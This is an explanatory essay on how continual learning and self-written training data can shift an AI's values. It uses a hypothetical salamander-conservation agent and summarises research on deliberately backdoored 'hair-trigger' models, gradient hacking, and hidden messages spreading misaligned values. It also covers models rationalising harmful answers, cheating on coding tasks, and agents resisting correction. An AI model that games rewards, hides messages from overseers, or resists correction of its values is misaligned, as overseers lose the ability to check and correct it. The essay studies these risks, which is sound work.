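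They also proved a result about where the extra drift comes from. Let P₀ be the original model, T the policy that copying the teacher leads to, and Q the policy closest to P₀ among those that succeed as often as T. Then, in its simplest form,

D_KL(T ‖ P₀) = D_KL(Q ‖ P₀) + D_KL(T ‖ Q).

The earlier budget test illustrates the last term. Of the policies that always pass, the one closest to the original chooses B 15% of the time and is 0.63 nats away from it. A teacher that also always passes but chooses B 80% of the time is 1.68 nats away. The extra 1.05 nats come entirely from the teacher's preference for B over A, which doesn't affect whether a plan passes. A rebinding is therefore a clear case of the drift that self-distillation adds and reinforcement learning tends to avoid.

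The mildest results come from models that people use. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before that stage and wrongly after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low (below 10%, by their definition) or moderate, though it was higher for knowledge and culture. Most continual-learning studies report far more forgetting.

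The difference probably lies in the training data. Developers of widely used models train on large, varied collections, whereas continual-learning experiments often go through narrow tasks one at a time. A conservation agency that repeatedly fine-tuned its agent on the agent's own notes about one group of animals after another would be closer to the experiments. It could still use the same method of counting how many individual cases change after an update. Suppose a model chooses the reading the agency wants in 80 of 100 test cases both before and after an update. Ten cases may have changed from wanted to unwanted readings and ten the other way, so the unwanted readings would affect different animals in the field.

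### A lost safeguard or a new meaning

A model that forgets a safeguard stops doing something it used to do, in a situation it still describes the same way. For example, it writes malware that it used to refuse to write. A model that rebinds a value still acts on the value but applies it to different things. After adopting B, the salamander agent still protects species, perhaps with great energy, but it funds three populations instead of five.

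The benchmarks above can detect the first of these changes. They use fixed requests that people wrote in familiar categories, and nearly everyone agrees which answers are safe, so an agent that had switched to B could pass all of them. For example, it would still refuse to help a poacher collect salamanders, because that is wrong on either reading. The general skill tests wouldn't reveal the switch either, as with RL's Razor.

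A falling score can also have different causes. Suppose a coding agent comes to believe that a program is malware only if someone releases it, and that anything it writes in a test environment is therefore harmless. It would refuse fewer requests for malicious code, and its score would look the same as if it had forgotten to refuse. The two problems would need different fixes. More practice at refusing might help an agent that forgot, but an agent with the new definition might learn to refuse the practice requests and still apply that definition everywhere else.

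Checking the words a model uses for its values isn't enough either. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports that core value keywords survived many rounds of self-modification, and warns that this doesn't guarantee aligned behaviour. The phrase "protect every species" could likewise remain in the agent's notes after the switch to B.

A test for rebinding has to use cases where the two readings disagree, such as salamander plans on a tight budget. Somebody has to think of these cases, and a benchmark written before the discovery won't include them, because the two readings hardly seemed different then.

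### Can one small step change everything?

The gradualist argument assumes that a small step in the weights causes a small change in behaviour, so that later training can correct it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, deliberately built models for which this is false. They took two ordinary assistants, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and trained each one to minimise the sum of two losses:

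L(θ; safe answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); harmful answers).

The first term trains the model to answer safely with its present weights. The second computes the weights after one gradient step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples, and trains the model to give harmful answers with those weights. As a result, the finished model behaves well until someone updates its weights.

The table shows the percentage of safe responses that the Llama models gave to a set of harmful requests they hadn't seen in training.

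| Data used for a single update | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| The 32 examples used to build the fragile model | 97.3 | 8.5 |
| Other examples from the same collection | 97.3 | 9.4 |
| A different collection of instructions | 98.7 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5 | 92.3 |

The same method produced models that began to give dishonest answers or reveal private information after one update. It had limits, as the last row shows, and it failed when the researchers made the step ten times smaller. A shorter summary of the work by Bakman and colleagues adds that the misbehaviour can persist through hundreds of further updates.

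Such models are possible because different weights can compute exactly the same function. Take a tiny network with two weights, whose output is f = w₂w₁x. With both weights equal to 1, the output is x. With w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01, the output is also x, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Now take one gradient step, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The output changes by about

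−ηg x²(w₁² + w₂²).

The factor in brackets is 2 for the first network and about 10,000 for the second. An update on the same example at the same learning rate therefore moves the second network's output about 5,000 times as far. Bakman and colleagues use a more general version of this construction to prove that no amount of questioning can certify how a model will behave after its next update.

They don't claim that ordinary training produces models like this, and in their own tests it mostly didn't. The ordinary Llama hardly changed. The ordinary Mistral's score on the same harmful requests fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after one step on mathematics problems, although its other safety scores fell by less than 3 points. A gradualist can still argue that small steps usually have small effects, but the learning rate doesn't guarantee it, so a developer who wants to know what an update did to a model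 has to test it afterward.

### What an anchor can hold

Developers have several ways to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. A common one is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. If R(y) is the reward for an answer and π_ref is a fixed reference model, training maximises

E[R(y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger β ties the model more tightly to the reference. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β), so the penalty leaves the reference model's odds of B over A in place and multiplies them by e^((R_B − R_A)/β). The table applies this to the salamander agent. It shows how often the trained agent would choose B if the rewards for the two readings differed by 0.3.

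| β | Reference: agent before the survey. Reward favours B | Reference: agent with its notes. Reward favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 84% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99% | 17% |

A strong penalty keeps the agent near whichever reading the reference model favoured. A reference model from before the survey keeps the agent near A, whether or not the agency still wants that, while one from after the agent adopted B keeps it near B, even if training rewards A.

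Researchers have used such penalties specifically for safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the model with a frozen, already aligned version on safety examples, because the frozen model's full set of probabilities carries more information than a standard refusal. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restricts the penalty to safety-related tokens, which leaves the model freer to learn everything else. This restriction makes sense for refusals, but in the salamander case the word whose meaning shifts is "species", which nobody would think to list as a safety-related token.

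The penalty may also matter less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues cite Lai and colleagues, who attribute reinforcement learning's limited forgetting more to how rewards guide the updates than to any explicit penalty. RL's Razor found that on-policy data also helps, but the collapse in tool use shows that it isn't sufficient.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives a simpler demonstration. The lab fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own answers. On average this should change nothing, since the model already matches its own output, yet it became worse at following instructions. The likely reason is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Each update then changes the model a little, so the remaining answers come from an earlier version of it. A self-taught reasoning loop that trains on a large batch of its own text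 could drift in the same way, even if its filter favoured no particular kind of answer.

The lab had more success with a frozen earlier version as the teacher. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. It then tried to restore what the training had damaged by having the student answer general chat prompts while the original Qwen3-8B scored every token.

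| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat written by the original model prevented most of the loss in instruction-following, but no mixture prevented all of it. Training only a small adapter didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less. Distillation from the frozen original then restored instruction-following almost to its original level, and the model kept its new knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab suggests alternating the two stages, so that a model learns something new and then recovers its old behaviour. A similar repair by Shenfeld and colleagues restored only part of what their fine-tuned models had lost.

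Developers can also average the new weights with the old ones. When Wang and colleagues averaged the two equally, their mathematics model recovered most of its loss on a set of hard science questions and about a quarter of its loss on logic puzzles, but lost some of its gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models in this way doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. Averaging two models also may not produce a sensible compromise between their values. An agent halfway between A and B might protect all five populations in one session and abandon two of them in the next.

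A frozen teacher never learns. Shenfeld and colleagues found that freezing the teacher kept training stable but gave worse results than letting it slowly follow the student. They also found that using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. Wang and colleagues got their best results in mathematics by keeping the teacher fixed for a while, replacing it with the current student, and fixing it again. This is a sensible compromise for skills, but each replacement also makes any drift in values so far part of the new standard. If the agent has moved to B by the next replacement, training with the new teacher will keep it there.

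Even a permanently frozen teacher might not steer the student toward A. It judges each word based on what the student has already written, so if the student begins a plan by explaining the continuum, that explanation becomes part of the teacher's context too. The teacher is then in much the same position as the original agent with its notes open, and that agent chose B. The teacher can show the student how it used to treat five separate species, but it has never learned what the agency would want if there were no separate species.

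## What guides an AI's values once it writes its own training data?

A frozen teacher can't provide guidance on what the salamander agent should protect once there are no separate species, so the agent has to work that out by reasoning. In the example, it moved from reading A (keep every population) to reading B (maximise genetic variety) in only a few lines of notes. If developers train each new version on notes like these, the agent's own arguments gradually replace human raters as the guide to its values.

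### Simpler values in a new ontology

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes this kind of reasoning in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers in cases where the intuitions don't.

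Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, preserving the values and goals one already has. Utilitarians care far more about simplicity, so they accept some conclusions that most people reject. In other areas people hardly systematize at all. Few feel the need for a theory of their taste in food, for example. Ngo expects early general AI to be more conservative than humans, if anything, because human brains have less capacity and less data, so they need to simplify more.

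However, a value's simplicity depends on the agent's ontology. Ngo argues that a value has an advantage if the agent can easily express it in the concepts it already uses to predict the world. When the salamander agent believed in five species, "keep all five" was a very simple goal. Once it sees a continuum, A requires a list of five stretches of mountain and some reason for drawing the lines there, whereas B requires only a measure of genetic variety, which the agent already computes. So the discovery makes B more attractive but provides no evidence about what the agency wants.

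Ngo gives a similar example, in which an AI that values obedience and human morality might systematize them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. He lists this as a possible outcome that could undermine the original values, along with an AI turning curiosity and a liking for new tools into a drive for power over the world. He doesn't think systematization is always bad, but he thinks it is hard to predict or detect.

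### Why a discovery would lead an agent to reflect

An agent could change its ontology without asking what its goals now mean. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that capable agents will often ask, though it reports that several other researchers disagreed. An agent working on a long task has to question its subgoals, such as whether a survey is still worth finishing, and the essay argues that this habit could spread to its main goals. Conflicts between goals, situations that its instructions don't cover, and ontological shifts might all trigger such questioning. The essay illustrates ontological shifts with the philosopher Derek Parfit.

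Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity, such as the memories and intentions that link one day to the next. If so, he reasoned, no sharp boundary separates a person's future self from other people, and it would be incoherent to care a great deal about one's own future welfare and not at all about anyone else's.

Parfit's argument moves from a claim about what exists to one about what to care about, but the first doesn't entail the second. Someone could accept Parfit's account of the self, conclude that their own future matters less than they had thought, and care no more about strangers than before. The salamander agent's move from the continuum to B has the same structure.

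Another example in the essay is a hypothetical language model that values the welfare of conscious beings and then comes to believe that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. The model might keep valuing the everyday concept, as many people with this view do. It might instead attach the value to something more basic in its new understanding of what exists, or decide that nothing matters. The same discovery could lead to any of these outcomes, though the model's developers would probably find the last one alarming.

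An agent with persistent memory can save such conclusions. If many copies share the memory, one copy's reflection can change what all the others value.

### An argument in place of many corrections

In Turner's diamond story, a few mistaken rewards do little harm because many others outweigh them. The salamander agent decides what to protect with a single argument of four or five steps, so one weak step can change the result. Gradient descent then makes the whole argument more likely, including the weak step. It doesn't compare the argument with the one the agent might have made for A, so in that sense training only reinforces a rebinding that already happened in the argument.

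Ngo suggests that values could become more systematic when gradient descent distils a model's own thoughts about how to trade off goals in a new situation into its weights. A model might also do this on purpose, by working out which new values would best unify its current ones and intending for training to make them permanent. Ngo calls this gradient hacking, which means a model deliberately steering its own training. A model that writes its own training text, as in SEAL, would only need to write down what it wanted its successor to believe.

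A single argument also hides how uncertain the choice was. Suppose twenty fresh copies of the agent each studied the genome data, and fourteen argued for B while six argued for A. That split would show the agency that the data don't settle the question. But if the developers consolidate the notes from one session, the next version learns whichever conclusion that session happened to reach. Repeating the reflection a few times before training would therefore be a useful check, and it would take little effort compared with weeks of genome work. It would show how reliably this model reaches B, though even if all twenty copies argued for B, that wouldn't show that the agency wanted it.

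### Can a reflective agent guard its own values?

One reason for hope is that an agent that can reason about its values can also protect them. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the robot eventually understands its training well enough to predict how future updates will change what it wants. If an update would make it care less about diamonds, the robot foresees a future with fewer diamonds and avoids that update. Turner imagines it setting up tripwires that restore an earlier version of its weights if its values drift. An agent with good values might do this better than its developers could, because it would always be watching for changes.

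But the agent has to recognise a change as drift. The salamander agent thinks A was a rough version of what the agency wanted and B is the accurate one, so it doesn't think it has abandoned its goal. If it checked its new plans against "what the agency really cares about", they would pass. It might then defend B as carefully as Turner's robot defends diamonds, and treat the agency's attempt to restore A as the drift it should prevent.

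Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values the company wants the model to have. In a passage quoted in the continual-learning essay, Anthropic expresses a different hope, that Claude can reach a reflective equilibrium in which it has thought carefully about its core values and finds them to be "ones it genuinely endorses". Values that an agent understands and agrees with may well hold up better in unfamiliar situations than rules it merely follows. Still, the agency can't use endorsement to determine which reading is right, because an agent that has switched to B endorses B.

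In the same passage, Anthropic asks Claude to tell it if Claude comes to disagree with something after genuine reflection. That request could be more useful to the conservation agency. If the agent reported that it now took "protect every species" to mean B, the agency could respond before anyone trained a model on the notes, and its response would provide the value signal the session lacked. However, the agent may think it has only clarified its instructions and so has nothing to report.

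Some evidence suggests that training can make good values robust. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, as described in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But adversarial pressure comes from someone else, and an agent may be much less suspicious of an argument it came up with itself during honest work.

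### What memory passes on

New beliefs can greatly change an agent's behaviour even if its stated values stay the same. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) gives the example of an agent that stores the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AIs. It still aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, but it now applies those values to a different set of beings. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

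Developers would like an agent to learn useful things without learning anything that shifts its values. Herd thinks these two kinds of learning are hard to separate, and the salamander case supports him, because the agency's plans don't make biological sense without the continuum. He also expects that long reflection could make an agent's values more coherent until they stabilize, which he calls value crystallization. The values an agent settles on might depend heavily on the order in which it happened to think of things. If so, two copies of the same agent could end up with different stable values after a few months in different jobs.

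Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that the values most likely to spread through memory are those that give an agent a reason to spread them. An agent that wants long-term influence has such a reason, because later copies that share its values will help it, while an agent that cares only about finishing today's task does not. Values that favor long-term influence could therefore become common even if they first appear in very few sessions, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous. In his example, an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems occasionally leaves a note about this in a memory that people can't read. Later copies build on the note until the concern is strong enough to motivate taking power over the developer.

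The odds formula from the self-taught loops shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a model has an influence-seeking value in one session in a thousand, and the notes from those sessions multiply the odds of that value by 1.2 in each round of memory updates. After 40 rounds, the odds are about 1,470 times higher, and the value appears in roughly 60% of sessions. The factor of 1.2 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real factor. Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples yet.

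His argument implies that an agent that wants salamanders to survive for fifty years has some reason to make sure later copies share its reading of that goal, because the goal is long-term. This is true of both A and B. Even a decent agent might fill its notes with arguments for its own reading simply because it cares about the animals.

Mallen also distinguishes between ways of training on deployment data. If human raters score how well the agent does its tasks, the raters decide what gets reinforced, and the agent has no intended way to pass a message to its successors. It does have one if developers fine-tune the model on its records so that it remembers them. By this reasoning, distilling an agent's notes gives it much more control over its successors' values than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would.

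### Byrnes's dilution argument

Everything so far assumes that the agent starts its reflections with decent values, which it got from human text and its developers. Byrnes expects those values to fade if an AI keeps learning from itself for long enough. He argued this in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) and in the discussion below it.

Random actions almost never achieve anything difficult, so Byrnes asks how an AI finds the actions that do. He thinks only two explanations work in practice: imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do, and consequentialism, in which it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. He attributes the abilities of current language models almost entirely to imitation. Most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless, so the models aren't either. An AI that searches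 for whatever works lacks this safeguard, and its belief that lying is bad tends to become a belief that getting caught lying is bad.

Byrnes then imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He doubts they could develop new sciences and industries, as humanity did, for the same reason that underlies his linear-algebra example. If they could, some process in the box would have to select which new ideas to build into the weights. Keeping whatever seemed right would let errors pile up, so the models would need some ground truth to test ideas against. Byrnes argues that this test would act as an objective, and that the models would come to pursue it ruthlessly as the influence of human text faded.

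If each round of training adds self-written text equal to 1% of the original human text, the model's own text makes up half of the total after 100 rounds and 90% after 900. Good character doesn't necessarily fade at the same rate as the human text's share, because training on self-written text can preserve character as well as erode it, and the main dispute was over which it does.

Byrnes's main opponent was a commenter preparing a series of essays on continual learning, apparently the one that Subramani and Arike later published with several colleagues. The commenter agreed that open-ended learning probably needs weight updates, but doubted that the objective would end up purely consequentialist. People interpret their experiences in light of values they already have, and what they learn often reinforces those values. People working hard towards a goal usually notice if the result conflicts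 with something they care about more. An AI might likewise check what it learns against its existing character before keeping it.

The commenter also pointed out that people learn from many kinds of surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor ruthless pursuit of an outcome. Byrnes replied that this kind of learning changes an agent's beliefs, whereas his argument is about how the agent chooses what to do, since better predictions don't determine which outcomes it wants.

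### Topping up the character

The commenter also proposed continuing character training throughout, so that it always makes up a meaningful share of what the model learns. According to *A list of research directions in character training*, the first open-source method for character training, from 2025, includes a stage that distills from a stronger teacher with a constitution in its context. The continual-learning essay suggests that companies could give a model a small amount of character training each day before redeploying it, similar to a protocol that Jackson and colleagues described in 2026.

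A steady dose can stop a decline without reversing it completely. In the earlier example of drift, each round of consolidation lowered the agent's chance of choosing A, initially 90%, by a fiftieth. Suppose that after each round, character training closes a share c of the gap between the current chance and 90%. Over many rounds the chance settles at

p = 0.9c / (1 − 0.98(1 − c)).

If c is 0.1, the chance settles at about 76%, so the agent keeps most of its preference for A indefinitely. If c is 0.01, the chance settles at about 30%.

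Byrnes in effect argues that c will shrink. He argues that character training works because a model has learned from human text that someone who says "I will be honest" is likely to be honest afterwards. If everyone who had written those words had gone on to lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect a constitution's words to have their usual effect.

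Developers could instead have a fixed judge score the model's behaviour, so that at least the judge wouldn't drift. Byrnes thinks strong training against a fixed judge would teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, while weak training would eventually fail to correct a model that had drifted too far.

Even if he is wrong about that, a constitution doesn't automatically define its words in a new ontology. If the agency's constitution includes the rule "protect every species", an agent that has adopted B can study it every day and still read it as supporting B. The calculation above therefore applies only if someone has written A into the constitution.

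Two recent experiments give evidence on how well topping up works. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave already aligned models further training on 60,000 examples of educational material about chemistry. This weakened the models' values, and attempts to get round their safeguards succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, the rate stayed at about 2%. So a small amount of the original safety data can be enough when the new material is harmless and the model is still close to where it started. These models hadn't drifted in the way Byrnes worries about.

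Character training worked much less well when rewards directly opposed the character. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on constitutions whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both the character-trained models and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. When a judge also rewarded the character-trained models for following their constitution on some of the other prompts, their rate after 120 steps was 65%. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, adding the constitution reward didn't reduce the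 cheating.

Even more relevant to rebinding, the character-trained models argued in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The character-trained models kept the rule against harm but narrowed it until it allowed the answer that earned the reward. Reminding them of their constitution didn't restore their refusals.

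The salamander agent widens a rule, whereas these models narrowed one, and it isn't rewarded for abandoning populations. But the experiment shows that a model can keep a rule and still reason its way around it, and that character training may make such reasoning more common. Teaching models why they have their rules might help. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules to excuse breaking them. In their own experiments, giving reasons made little difference. But the reasons they tried were rather odd. One constitution justified avoiding harm on the grounds that it helps America's lead in AI, so this isn't a strong test of whether good reasons help.

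### Which of these claims could researchers test?

Researchers could test Byrnes's claim about character training by letting a model train on its own work for many rounds, saving a copy every few rounds, and giving each copy the same small amount of character training. If he is right, the character training should improve the later copies less, even after allowing for how badly each one behaved beforehand. If it works equally well on all of them, repeating it periodically could keep working for much longer than he expects.

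His claim about fixed judges is also testable. Researchers could compare the judge's scores throughout training with scores from people who played no part in it. If the judge's scores keep rising while the people's scores level off or fall, the model is learning to raise the judge's scores without behaving better. The experiments by Khursheed and colleagues don't settle this, because their constitution judge didn't score the rewritten harmful requests. Developers could run into such a gap in coverage long before a model learned to fool anyone.

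Researchers could test the commenter's claim that existing values shape what an agent learns by giving two models with different characters the same stream of tasks and letting each write its own training notes. The models' values should stay apart or even diverge if the commenter is right, and converge if the tasks matter more than the starting character. Herd points out that such experiments don't need very capable agents. A model with one of today's memory systems in a text-based virtual world would be enough to see whether stored beliefs change how it applies its values.

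The premise that any lasting test of new ideas must make an AI ruthless is much harder to check. Byrnes concedes that the discussion is difficult because nobody has spelled out how the system in the box would work. Mathematics is a partial example, since a proof checker provides a ground truth that has no bearing on how to treat people. A model trained for years on its verdicts might become ruthless about proofs and remain decent about everything else. The fall in refusals after Absolute-Zero's coding practice suggests that developers shouldn't count on that. But those models received no character training during the practice, so the result doesn't show whether such training would have prevented the fall.

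### Keeping the updates readable

While these questions are open, developers could keep as much of an agent's learning as possible in text. If the salamander agent's conclusions stay in a notes file, someone at the agency can find the sentence that replaces "every species" with "genetic variety" and delete it. An automatic monitor can also search the file for such changes. Neither is easy once the conclusion is in the weights, and restoring an older version of the model would also remove the useful biology. Developers may also learn more about an agent's values from what it chooses to write down than from its answers, as one reader of the continual-learning essay suggested.

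Readable memory has its own risks. An agent can copy text files more easily than weights, so a harmful set of notes could spread to other agents without anyone stealing the model. Mallen warns that models might hide messages in innocent-looking text, and subliminal learning makes that more plausible. Keeping notes readable also doesn't help if nobody reads them, and stored strategies alone made the coding agent mentioned earlier refuse far fewer malicious requests.

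The main objection is that text may not be an adequate substitute for weight updates. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that context and written memory can replace them for most practical purposes. That may be true of office work, where an agent mostly needs to remember people, procedures and past mistakes, but it is more doubtful for research in which new concepts build on one another. Subramani and Arike, like Mallen, worry that agents limited to readable memory would lose out to competitors without that limit. The continual-learning essay suggests that companies might then keep their freely updating agents for internal research and release only tested snapshots. That would protect the public from untested updates, but the values of the agents making the most discoveries would be the hardest to inspect.

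Subramani and Arike suggest making the updates that matter most for safety in an agent's prompt and the rest in its weights. For the salamanders, the developers could train knowledge of the continuum into the model and keep the instruction about what to protect in a short text that only the agency can edit. The agent would lose little ability, since the instruction is only a few lines long, and the agency could change it without retraining the model. Training might still make the model lean towards B, so the agency would need to test the new model with that text removed.
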